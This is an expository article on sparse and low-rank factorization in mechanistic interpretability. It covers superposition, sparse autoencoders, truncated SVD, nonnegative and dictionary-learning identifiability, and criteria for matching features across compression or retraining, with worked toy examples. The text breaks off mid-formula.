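# Sparse and low-rank factorization for interpretability: which factors survive pruning, and what is lost

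## What it means to factor a representation, and why sparsity might make it readable

Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. Many of its methods rely on factorization, which rewrites a large block of those numbers as a sum of simpler parts, called factors. Researchers then look for a meaning in each factor. A language model can yield thousands of factors, too many to read, so researchers keep only some of them or reduce each one to a few entries. A description with few nonzero numbers is called sparse. Sparse descriptions are usually easier to read than dense ones, but much of the dispute about these methods is over whether sparse descriptions are also true.

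### Activations, weight matrices and factors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer the input is a list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list into the next by computing each output number as a weighted sum of the input numbers. Activations change with each input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. The word "representation" covers both activations and weights.

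Take a matrix that turns four numbers into three:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\2&0&1\\0&3&0\\0&-3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix *W* has twelve entries but performs only two operations. The first adds inputs one and two, then sends twice the sum to output one and the sum itself to output three. The second subtracts input four from input three and sends three times the difference to output two. Each operation is a factor, described by a pair of vectors. The read vector holds the weights that combine the inputs into a single number, and the write vector holds the multiples of that number sent to each output. Here the pairs are (1, 1, 0, 0) with (2, 0, 1), and (0, 0, 1, −1) with (0, 3, 0). For the input (1, 2, 5, 1), the read vectors give 3 and 4, so the output is 3·(2, 0, 1) + 4·(0, 3, 0) = (6, 12, 3), the same as multiplying the input by *W*. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such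 factors that add up to it, which is 2 for *W*.

Real factors have the same form but are much longer. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) factored a matrix from scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The matrix takes in 1,200 numbers, one per gene, and outputs another 1,200, so every factor has read genes and write genes. One factor has IL7R among its top read genes and HLA-DRA among its top write genes, and it helps distinguish B cells from T cells and natural killer cells. When what a factor represents can be named like this, it is called the factor's semantic program.

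The toy matrix *W* has more than one exact factorization. It also equals half the product of the pair (1, 1, 1, −1) and (2, 3, 1), plus half the product of the pair (1, 1, −1, 1) and (2, −3, 1). These factors are harder to interpret because each one involves all four inputs and all three outputs. The new pairs have 14 nonzero entries in total, while the original pairs have 7. Since both factorizations reconstruct *W* exactly, reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them, but a preference for fewer nonzero entries selects the more readable one.

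### Superposition

Naming neurons one at a time would be simpler than factoring, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit in a vision network that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Other neurons do respond to a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case, an image classifier in which every neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout.

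The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. This explanation assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and not necessarily to one neuron. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

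Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, but this causes little error when the features are rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive *h* means the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because *h* is then zero and both look absent. If each is present independently in one input in a hundred, this happens in one input in ten thousand. However, decoding *h* this way requires treating positive and negative values separately. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

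The pentagon shows why neurons in such a network are hard to label. At most one of its five directions can be perpendicular to a given axis, so each of the layer's two neurons depends on at least four features. Someone who collects the inputs that raise one neuron's value will find a mix of different features.

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes two neurons each respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. Whether the cause is overlap or rotation matters less for reading a network than it might seem, since both require looking for meaningful directions that don't align with individual neurons.

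### Sparse autoencoders, pruning and ablation

The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the model's activations. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Training reduces the error of this approximation while limiting how many features can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation one might hope to split into "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Matrix factorization instead splits the weights that produce the activations.

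Pruning means deleting parts to get a smaller object. The parts may be single weights, entries of a factor, whole factors, or nodes of the network, and the consequences depend on which kind is deleted. Ablation measures a part's effect by replacing its contribution with something uninformative and recording what changes. In the toy example, setting the second factor's reading to zero turns the output (6, 12, 3) into (6, 0, 3). If that factor reads 1 on average across many inputs, replacing its reading with the average gives (6, 3, 3) instead. The two choices give different estimates of how much the factor matters. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, prefer the average for their main comparisons because it removes what the part contributes about the particular input but keeps its usual level.

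### Four things called sparsity

Papers in this field use "sparse" for at least four different properties, and a method can have one without the others.

Kendiukhov's compressed versions of the scGPT matrix separate two of them. A low-rank surrogate keeps only the 64 strongest factors, but each retains all 1,200 read and 1,200 write entries. A hard-sparse surrogate keeps 16 factors and sets all but 60 read genes and 60 write genes in each to exactly zero, which leaves 1,920 numbers in place of the matrix's 1.44 million.

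A representation can also be sparse in the sense that few features are active on each input, though the full dictionary may be enormous. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, and SAEs are trained to produce it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) pursues it too, but splits weights instead of activations. It decomposes a small language model into read/write pairs and trains a selector to mark the pairs that matter at each position in a text. The training objective does not shorten the vectors themselves. Finally, the model as a whole can have few nonzero weights, either because someone pruned it after training or because training held most weights at zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

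| What is few | What one counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Read/write pairs in the sum | 64 factors for a 1,200 × 1,200 matrix (Kendiukhov) |
| Nonzero entries per factor | Inputs and outputs that each factor touches | 60 read and 60 write genes per factor (Kendiukhov) |
| Active features per input | Dictionary items in use on one input | 205 of about 10,000 per text position (Bushnaq and colleagues) |
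| Nonzero weights in the model | Weights that survive anywhere in the network | About 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models (Gao and colleagues) |

Evidence about one row does not necessarily apply to another. The scGPT results concern the number of factors and the number of entries in each. Studies that train a decomposition twice and check whether the same features reappear mostly use SAEs, so they concern the number of active features per input. Weight-pruning experiments concern the last row, and the sparse factors of Yan and colleagues belong in the second.

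### The case for sparsity

People can follow only so many parts at once. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason to decompose a network, since decomposition lets someone reason about the model without holding all of it in mind. Having few parts helps, and so does having few connections per part, because explaining a part means tracing what feeds into it and what it feeds into.

Yan and colleagues tested whether sparse connections help beyond what factoring alone gives. They factored one matrix from GPT-2 Small, an older language model, in three ways. Two factorizations were exact but had dense vectors, one from a standard algorithm and one from a random choice of write vectors. The third was approximate and had sparse vectors. On tasks such as choosing the right pronoun, the sparse version needed fewer connections to keep the same performance. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because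 the matrix takes 3,072 numbers in and gives 768 out, so each dense factor uses 3,840 connections. But the result was not guaranteed, since the sparse version might have needed so many more factors that it used more connections overall.

Having fewer connections helps little if the remaining ones are still hard to understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether sparsity makes individual weights easier to interpret. They set each sampled weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule also worked on new text. In a model trained with about 98% of its weights at zero, 9.6% of the remaining weights passed the strictest version of the test, compared with 1.5% in a dense model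 of the same architecture. The best sparse model they examined reached 15%. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a short explanation, but most of the nonzero weights still had none.

### The case against

A description can be short because its subject is simple or because it leaves things out, and the description alone doesn't show which. Suppose someone deletes the second factor of the toy matrix. That factor contributes nothing on inputs whose third and fourth numbers are equal, so deleting it doesn't change the output for them. Someone who tested only such inputs would conclude that the one-factor description is complete, although it has lost half of what the matrix does.

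A strict sparsity limit can also distort the features an SAE keeps, which is worse than omitting some. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5. It reconstructed the activations with a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The SAE lowers its error by blending features that tend to occur together, so that each learned feature partly covers several true ones. It also blends in negative amounts of features that tend not to occur together. In their hypothetical example, a "French poetry" feature contains a little negative "Harry Potter". Both training and the usual practice of ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity therefore favor the wrong dictionary here. Too loose a limit also produced blended features, although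 many correct ones survived. These data are synthetic, and nobody has the true feature list for a real language model. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have a method for estimating the right limit. Its estimate for the language model Gemma-2-2b coincided with the best performance on a separate test of the features, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme failure, in which a decomposition has a separate component for every training input. Each component yields exactly the right output for its input and is marked as important for that input alone. This explains each input with a single component, the fewest possible, and reproduces the model's outputs perfectly on the training data. But the decomposition is a lookup table that someone could write without examining the model's internals, and it would fail on new inputs. To rule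 it out, they require that removing any combination of the components marked unimportant leaves the output unchanged, a condition the lookup table cannot meet.

Factoring a representation does not have to lose information. Bağcı and colleagues split a polysemantic neuron into several subunits by dividing its incoming weights among them, so that the subunits always add up to the original activation. The subunits are easier to name and the network's output does not change, but the description is longer because it has more units.

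### Three questions about a compressed model

The toy matrix has two exact factorizations, and an algorithm that compresses it could produce either. "Factor 1" before compression may therefore be unrelated to "factor 1" after it. Any claim that a factor survived needs a rule for matching factors across compression, and the choice of rule can determine whether the factor counts as having survived.

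A small rise in prediction error can be a large loss in performance. The full set of factors that Bushnaq and colleagues found predicts text almost as well as the original model, with a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.72 against 2.71. When they kept only the factors marked as having any importance at each position, the error rose to 2.94. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation, so removing factors that each seemed dispensable undid about as much improvement as the model had gained over the rest of its training.

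*When is the remainder a faithful core?* A core is a small set of parts offered as an explanation of a model, and it is faithful if it describes how the model computes its outputs. A lookup table that gives the same outputs is not faithful, because it computes them differently. A core can also contain parts that matter to the model but are not enough to reproduce its performance. In scGPT, four of Kendiukhov's 64 factors account for 66.2% of the damage caused by removing factors one at a time, but those four alone sort cells into their main lineages with an accuracy of only 0.572, compared with 0.820 for all 64.

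## How low-rank and sparse factorizations choose their factors

Every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many exact factorizations, even ignoring reordering and rescaling of the factors. An algorithm that returns only one uses an extra rule to choose it, and that rule may have little to do with how the model works. The usual rules require the factors to be orthogonal, nonnegative, or sparse. Each rule recovers the true factors only under certain conditions, which are hard to check in a trained network.

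### Truncated singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) builds a matrix from perpendicular factors, strongest first. Among all read vectors *u* and write vectors *v* of length one, it finds the pair that makes $u^\top W v$ largest. That largest value is the first singular value, $\sigma_1$, and it measures the strength of the factor. Subtracting $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ from *W* leaves a remainder, and the same search on the remainder gives the second factor. The search ends when nothing remains, which takes as many rounds as the rank *r* of the matrix. (Software computes all the factors together, with the same result.) Each new read vector is perpendicular to all the earlier read vectors, and the same holds for the write vectors. The matrix is now a sum of terms that each have rank one:

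$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0.$$

Truncated SVD keeps only the first *k* terms. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, it stores about *k*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*. A 1,200 × 1,200 matrix like the one from scGPT therefore takes less storage only if *k* is below 600.

The case for truncation rests on the Eckart–Young theorem. As *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) states it, no matrix of rank *k* approximates *W* with a smaller squared error, summed over all entries, than the truncated matrix. That error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The squares of all the singular values add up to the squared norm of *W* (the sum of its squared entries), so one can report the percentage of the squared norm that truncation keeps.

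On the toy matrix from the previous section, SVD recovers the readable factors, up to scale, because their read vectors are perpendicular and so are their write vectors. The first factor, with a singular value of 4.24, subtracts input four from input three. The second, with a singular value of 3.16, adds inputs one and two. SVD can't return the harder-to-read factorization, because that factorization's write vectors are not perpendicular.

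### What truncation minimizes

The Eckart–Young theorem is about error in the matrix's entries, and a small error there can cause a large error in the matrix's output. Truncating the toy matrix to rank one keeps the subtraction factor and 64% of the squared norm. But that factor contributes nothing when the third and fourth inputs are equal, so if the model only receives such inputs, truncation removes the matrix's entire output.

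*AA-SVD* (2026) argues that plain truncation gives poor results in language models because it treats all input directions equally, although real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) adds that dropping directions that look negligible in the matrix can shift a layer's typical outputs, and that these shifts can compound from layer to layer.

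A common remedy is to run sample text through the model, measure how much the layer's inputs vary in each direction, scale the matrix accordingly, truncate it, and then undo the scaling. Abbasi and colleagues prove that, for a given rank, this minimizes the squared error in the layer's outputs on the sample. In the toy case where the third and fourth inputs are always equal, it would keep the addition factor and make no error. The guarantee covers only the sample, so truncation can still remove a direction that matters on rare inputs.

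Abbasi and colleagues use gradients to estimate how removing each factor would change the model's prediction error, rather than a layer's output error. A negative estimate means that removing the factor should reduce that error. Their method removes the weakest factors of each matrix first, but it chooses which matrix to cut next so that the predicted increases and decreases in error roughly cancel.

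The choice of error measure matters more in some cases than in others. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares several methods on a language model with 124 million parameters. At about the same compression, plain truncation raised the model's loss by 0.036, while SVD-LLM, which weights the error by the inputs, raised it by 0.020. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other, and plain truncation was slightly ahead on two. These conditions favoured truncation because the training procedure had pushed the model's weights towards low rank. *AA-SVD* describes severe degradation as a frequent outcome of plain truncation.

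### Low rank fixes a subspace, not the factors in it

Better weighting changes which directions survive, but not how the surviving part divides into factors. Put the read vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *U* and the write vectors as the columns of *V*, so that the sum of factors becomes $UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix *R*,

$$UV^\top=(UR)(R^{-1}V^\top).$$

The columns of *UR* are mixtures of the old read vectors, and the new write vectors compensate exactly for the mixing. In the two factorizations of the toy matrix, the read vectors of one are the sum and the difference of the read vectors of the other.

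In all these factorizations, the read vectors span the same subspace (the set of directions one can build by combining them), and the write vectors span a second shared subspace. A low-rank approximation therefore establishes which input directions the matrix responds to, but it leaves many possible sets of factors within those subspaces. With 64 factors, *R* has 4,096 entries, and only 64 degrees of freedom go to rescaling. Experiments on the matrix's inputs and outputs can't narrow the choice, so evidence for one set of factors has to come from elsewhere, such as which inputs occur together or how the rest of the network uses the output.

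SVD narrows the choice of factors by requiring the read vectors to be perpendicular to each other, and the write vectors likewise. If all the singular values differ, only one set of factors meets this requirement, apart from flipping the signs of a read vector and its write vector together. If two singular values are equal, SVD can return any perpendicular pair of read vectors in the plane that the two original read vectors span, with write vectors to match.

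### Two programs and a blend

Suppose a small matrix acts on two genes and contains two programs of equal strength. Program *a* = (1, 0) involves only gene 1, and program *b* = (0.6, 0.8) involves both genes. Each program reads and writes the same genes, so the matrix is

$$A=aa^\top+bb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. The first factor is (0.894, 0.447), which points along *a* + *b*, and the second is (0.447, −0.894), which points along *a* − *b*. Neither program appears among the factors. The reason is an identity:

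$$aa^\top+bb^\top=\tfrac12(a+b)(a+b)^\top+\tfrac12(a-b)(a-b)^\top.$$

If *a* and *b* have the same length, then *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* are perpendicular, so SVD returns the sum and the difference unless the programs are also perpendicular. In that case the singular values are equal, and SVD could return any of infinitely many pairs, including *a* and *b*.

Keeping only the first factor preserves 94.1% of the squared norm but loses the entire distinction between the two programs. The full matrix turns input *a* into (1.36, 0.48) and input *b* into (1.2, 0.8), while the truncated matrix turns both into (1.28, 0.64).

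Setting the smaller entry of the surviving factor to zero makes the factor sparse, but hides that the low-rank step blended the two programs. The factor becomes (0.894, 0), which is program *a* up to scale. Anyone who reads it will label it "program *a*", although *b* contributed exactly half of its strength, 0.8 out of 1.6. If the singular value stays at 1.6, the squared error rises from 5.9% to 32% of the squared norm. A reader can tell from this increase that something is missing, but not that the label is wrong.

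### When perpendicular factors are the right ones

SVD sometimes recovers what a network uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that compute how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on earlier ones. A head scores a pair of tokens with a single matrix, so both vectors in each factor of that matrix are read vectors, one for the current token and one for the earlier token.

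One toy model adds an attention head to a network like the one Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The head had to give a high score when one particular feature was present in the current token and another in the earlier one. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and its singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to track 20 pairs, and each pair matched its own singular vectors. The network had made the features the head needed orthogonal to each other, apparently because overlapping features are harder to reconstruct. The 20 pairs had different target strengths, which made the test easier, because SVD can't separate factors with equal singular values.

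Franco and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the network's features are spread evenly in all directions. GPT-2's features are not spread evenly, but when the toy features were about as uneven as GPT-2's, their average cosine similarity with the singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 means the same direction. This shows alignment but doesn't rule out blending, since the blended factor in the two-gene example has a cosine similarity of 0.894 with both *a* and *b*.

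The true features of real language models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If a head's singular vectors match features, its attention to a token should come from just a few of those vectors. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, one to four were typically enough in the heads they examined, on a task that involves working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same, so the directions that SVD picks have some special role in these heads.

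In the same experiment, the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values. This is a reason not to truncate, since truncation deletes those first. A factor with a small singular value can still matter a great deal if the inputs align strongly with it.

SVD also can't return more factors than the matrix has dimensions. When the toy head needed more features than it had dimensions, some of the features went into superposition, and the least important ones appeared to share singular vectors.

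### Nonnegative factors

Nonnegative matrix factorization forbids negative numbers in both read and write vectors, so factors can add to each other but never cancel. This rules out the difference factor (0.447, −0.894), but it isn't enough to recover the original programs from the two-gene matrix. *A* also equals the outer product of (1.36, 0.48) and (1, 0) plus the outer product of (0.48, 0.64) and (0, 1). All these numbers are nonnegative, and neither pair is one of the original programs.

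The problem is that gene 2 belongs only to program *b*, but no gene belongs only to program *a*. If we add a third gene that belongs only to *a*, so that *a* = (1, 0, 1) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the two programs become the only nonnegative solution with two factors, up to order and scale. SVD still blends them because they aren't perpendicular. Separability is the condition that every factor has at least one entry to itself. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to the analysis of satellite-type images that record many wavelengths, where it means that for each material, some pixel shows only that material.

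Separability of both the read and the write vectors guarantees a unique answer, but *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets do not satisfy it. A weaker condition also works. With *r* programs, each gene has *r* loadings, one per program, which one can treat as a point in *r*-dimensional space. The points are "sufficiently scattered" if their nonnegative combinations cover the cone

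$$\mathcal C=\Big\{x\ge 0:\ \textstyle\sum_i x_i\ \ge\ \sqrt{r-1}\,\lVert x\rVert\Big\}$$

and if they also meet a technical requirement that excludes borderline cases. This round cone just touches each face of the nonnegative region. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives the resulting theorem: if the read and the write vectors are both sufficiently scattered, and the number of factors equals the rank, then an exact nonnegative factorization is unique up to order and scale.

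The sufficiently scattered condition is much weaker than separability, as an example with three programs shows. Suppose there are six genes, each used by two of the programs, four times as strongly by one as by the other, with every possible arrangement occurring once. Separability fails because no gene belongs to a single program, but the genes are sufficiently scattered, as they would be with any ratio above two to one. The zeros are essential. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that some points must touch each face, so each program must leave some genes out completely.

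The uniqueness of nonnegative factors depends on a sparsity condition. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes it as unlikely in practice that both sets of vectors meet this condition. Usually only the sparse set does and the dense set does not, which is why researchers add penalties for nonzero entries or for factors that spread too far apart.

Neural network weights include negative numbers, so nonnegative factorization doesn't apply to them directly. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) computed the gradient of the model's chosen answer for each example, which measures how sensitive that answer is to each weight. They decomposed these gradients with SVD and also with a method that requires only the amount each factor contributes to each example to be nonnegative, so the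 factors themselves can contain negative numbers.

Matena and Raffel counted a factor as tuned to a prediction if the model gave the same answer to all 16 examples that relied on it most. On a task that sorted questions into ten topics, 94.7% of the nonnegative factors met this test, compared with 1.1% of the SVD factors. On a sentiment task, the figures were 69.5% and 19.9%. In the topic task, shifting the model's weights along a nonnegative factor disturbed that factor's top examples 25.5 times as much as random ones, compared with 4.5 times for SVD. Matena and Raffel suggest that the SVD factors capture broad patterns of variation instead of specific behaviours.

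Nonnegativity may not account for all of the improvement, since the method also drops the requirement that factors be perpendicular and decomposes products of gradients instead of the gradients themselves. The pass rate is also an imperfect measure. Simply clustering the examples gave pass rates near 100% on three of the four tasks, because each example then has only one factor, even when several influences shaped the answer.

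### Sparse dictionaries

SAEs address a problem called sparse dictionary learning. In this problem, each activation *y* equals *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions and the code *z* has at most *k* nonzero entries.

Uniqueness depends on the "spark" of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is larger than 2*k*, each activation has at most one code with *k* or fewer nonzero entries. If an activation had two such codes, their difference would be a nonzero code with at most 2*k* nonzero entries that the dictionary maps to zero. That would make 2*k* or fewer directions linearly dependent, which a spark above 2*k* rules out.

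Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, which places five features in two dimensions, has a spark of 3 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Its codes are therefore unique only when one feature is active at a time. Their arrangement of four features in two opposite pairs has a spark of 2, so uniqueness isn't guaranteed even for one active feature unless the codes must be nonnegative.

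All this assumes that the dictionary is known. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, under the same spark condition, enough suitable samples also determine the dictionary, up to order and scale. For *m* directions with *k* active at a time, its theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples. This number grows extremely fast, and is already 4,050 for ten directions with two active. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) proves that far fewer samples are enough when there are no more directions than dimensions, a condition that rules out superposition. For *r* directions, its bound is of the order of $r^3/(r-k)^2$, or about 16 times a constant in the same example, provided that the samples are well spread.

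*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a corresponding result for SAEs: an SAE's features are unique if it uses exactly *k* of them per input and reconstructs every activation perfectly. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so this result doesn't guarantee that retraining one will give the same features.

These theorems concern sparsity in the number of active features per input, not in the number of nonzero entries per factor. The two-gene matrix shows that different factorizations can tie for the fewest nonzero entries. Programs *a* and *b* have six between them, counting read and write vectors, and no exact factorization with two factors has fewer. But the programs (1.166, 0.412) and (0, 0.686) also reproduce *A*, up to rounding, with six nonzero entries. In this second factorization, gene 2 has a program to itself and gene 1 does not, the reverse of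 the first.

A search for sparse factors at least includes *a* and *b* among its candidates, whereas deleting small entries from SVD factors starts from a blend of the two, because SVD requires its factors to be perpendicular.

### Why rank one does not mean one mechanism

A factor with one read vector and one write vector looks like the simplest part a matrix could have. Yet two mechanisms that share a read vector fit into a single factor:

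$$uv^\top+uw^\top=u(v+w)^\top.$$

The toy matrix has a factor that adds inputs one and two and writes the result to outputs one and three. The matrix would be the same whether this factor was one mechanism with two outputs or two mechanisms that read the same sum. Mechanisms that share a write vector also combine into one factor, since $uv^\top+wv^\top=(u+w)v^\top$. The combined factor is more misleading if *u* and *w* respond to inputs that never occur together, because it then does one job on some inputs and an unrelated job on others.

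Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme example in which layers 21 neurons wide contain 64 superposed rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The construction, which comes from the LessWrong post *ping pong computation in superposition*, divides each layer into blocks of neurons and gives each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The active circuit's data alternate between its two blocks from one layer to the next, while a large negative bias silences the others. Eight blocks give 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. The post also reports a test of a larger version, with 16,384 circuits in a network 1,280 neurons wide.

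Because the pairs reuse the same blocks, groups of eight circuits start from the same neurons or end at the same neurons. The weights of the eight circuits in a group add up to a rank-one matrix, so eight rank-one factors reproduce the weights of all 64 circuits exactly. Splitting these factors further improves neither rank nor reconstruction error. It also doesn't reduce the number of factors in use on each input, which is one before and after the split.

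When Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a model's weights, they try to break this tie by penalizing factors that are important too often. For example, if two factors that each matter at 250 of a text's 1,000 positions can replace one that matters at 500, the total number of uses stays at 500. The penalty multiplies each factor's share of positions by the base-2 logarithm of one plus its number of uses, so it is lower for the two factors together (3.99) than for the single factor (4.48). They found this formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

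The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. In some of Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions, single factors seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the factor's reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Someone who looked only at the inputs with the highest readings would find one coherent meaning and miss the other. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a factor's computation is.

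## Deciding whether two factors are the same factor

Researchers can test whether a factor found after compression is the same as one found before by comparing the factors' directions, the subspaces that groups of factors span, the inputs that activate them, the effects of removing them, or the labels people give them. These tests often give conflicting results for the same pair of factors.

### Comparing directions

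An SAE feature has a read vector and a write vector, much like a factor of a matrix. The read (encoder) vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the write (decoder) vector is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which requires only the SAEs' weights. Many studies count two features as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7.

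A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. But 0.7 is a loose standard for identity because it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two perpendicular features can both match a third one halfway between them. The blended factor in the two-gene example would match either program.

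Cosines can also be high for reasons unrelated to features. Activations often cluster around a mean far from zero, so they point in roughly the same direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from Pythia-160M and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between different centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 once they subtracted the mean activation.

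### Pairing up two dictionaries

A similarity score alone does not determine which features to pair. Suppose one run produces features at 0 and 60 degrees in a plane, and another produces features at 40 and 100 degrees.

If the first run has features at 0 and 60 degrees and the second has features at 40 and 100, both first-run features have the one at 40 as their nearest neighbour, with cosines of 0.77 and 0.94. Requiring the two features to be each other's nearest neighbours keeps only the pair at 60 and 40 degrees. A one-to-one assignment, usually computed with the Hungarian algorithm, gives every feature its own partner and maximizes the total cosine. It matches 0 with 40 and 60 with 100, for a total of 1.53, because keeping the closest pair would force 0 and 100 together at a cosine of −0.17. With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, one of the two first-run features survives under the mutual nearest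 neighbour rule, and both survive under the other two rules.

The choice has mattered less in large dictionaries than this example suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment matched nearly the same features, with 97.8% overlap. However, the two dictionaries it compared were the same size. If one feature splits into three, a one-to-one rule can match only one of the three to the original feature.

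Some studies also use the encoder vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) runs the one-to-one assignment twice, once on encoder vectors and once on decoder vectors. It counts a feature as shared only if both assignments choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The cutoff can exclude most of the features on which the two assignments agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Both assignments chose the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the cutoff. When the smaller training set was 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%.

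All these rules can miss features that survive as a group. Comparing subspaces would catch them, and would treat the toy matrix's two factorizations as equivalent. But subspace overlap doesn't show which directions within the plane the model uses. It is also uninformative for whole dictionaries. The 16,384 features of a typical SAE span all 768 dimensions, so any two such dictionaries overlap completely. A useful test has to compare smaller groups, or the few directions along which a group varies most.

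### Comparing what features do

Two features can have the same decoder direction but respond to different inputs, such as different parts of an image, or always fire together but have perpendicular decoder directions. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently even when the SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. Measuring whether features fire together requires running the model on a lot of data, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to compare decoder weights instead.

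A more demanding test asks whether removing the two features has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs from five random seeds on layers of two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched features one-to-one by decoder cosine, removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ is the change from removing its match, the pair passes when

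$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

with both sums taken over a set of images.

In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. When Li reassigned the matches at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Pairs with high cosines often failed. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. Li also copied SAEs and shuffled the encoder vectors among the features in the copies, so each pair had identical decoder vectors but different triggers. None of those 640 pairs passed.

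The usual cutoff is too loose for this purpose, and a formula that Li derives shows why. Measured at the layer where the removal happens, the error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

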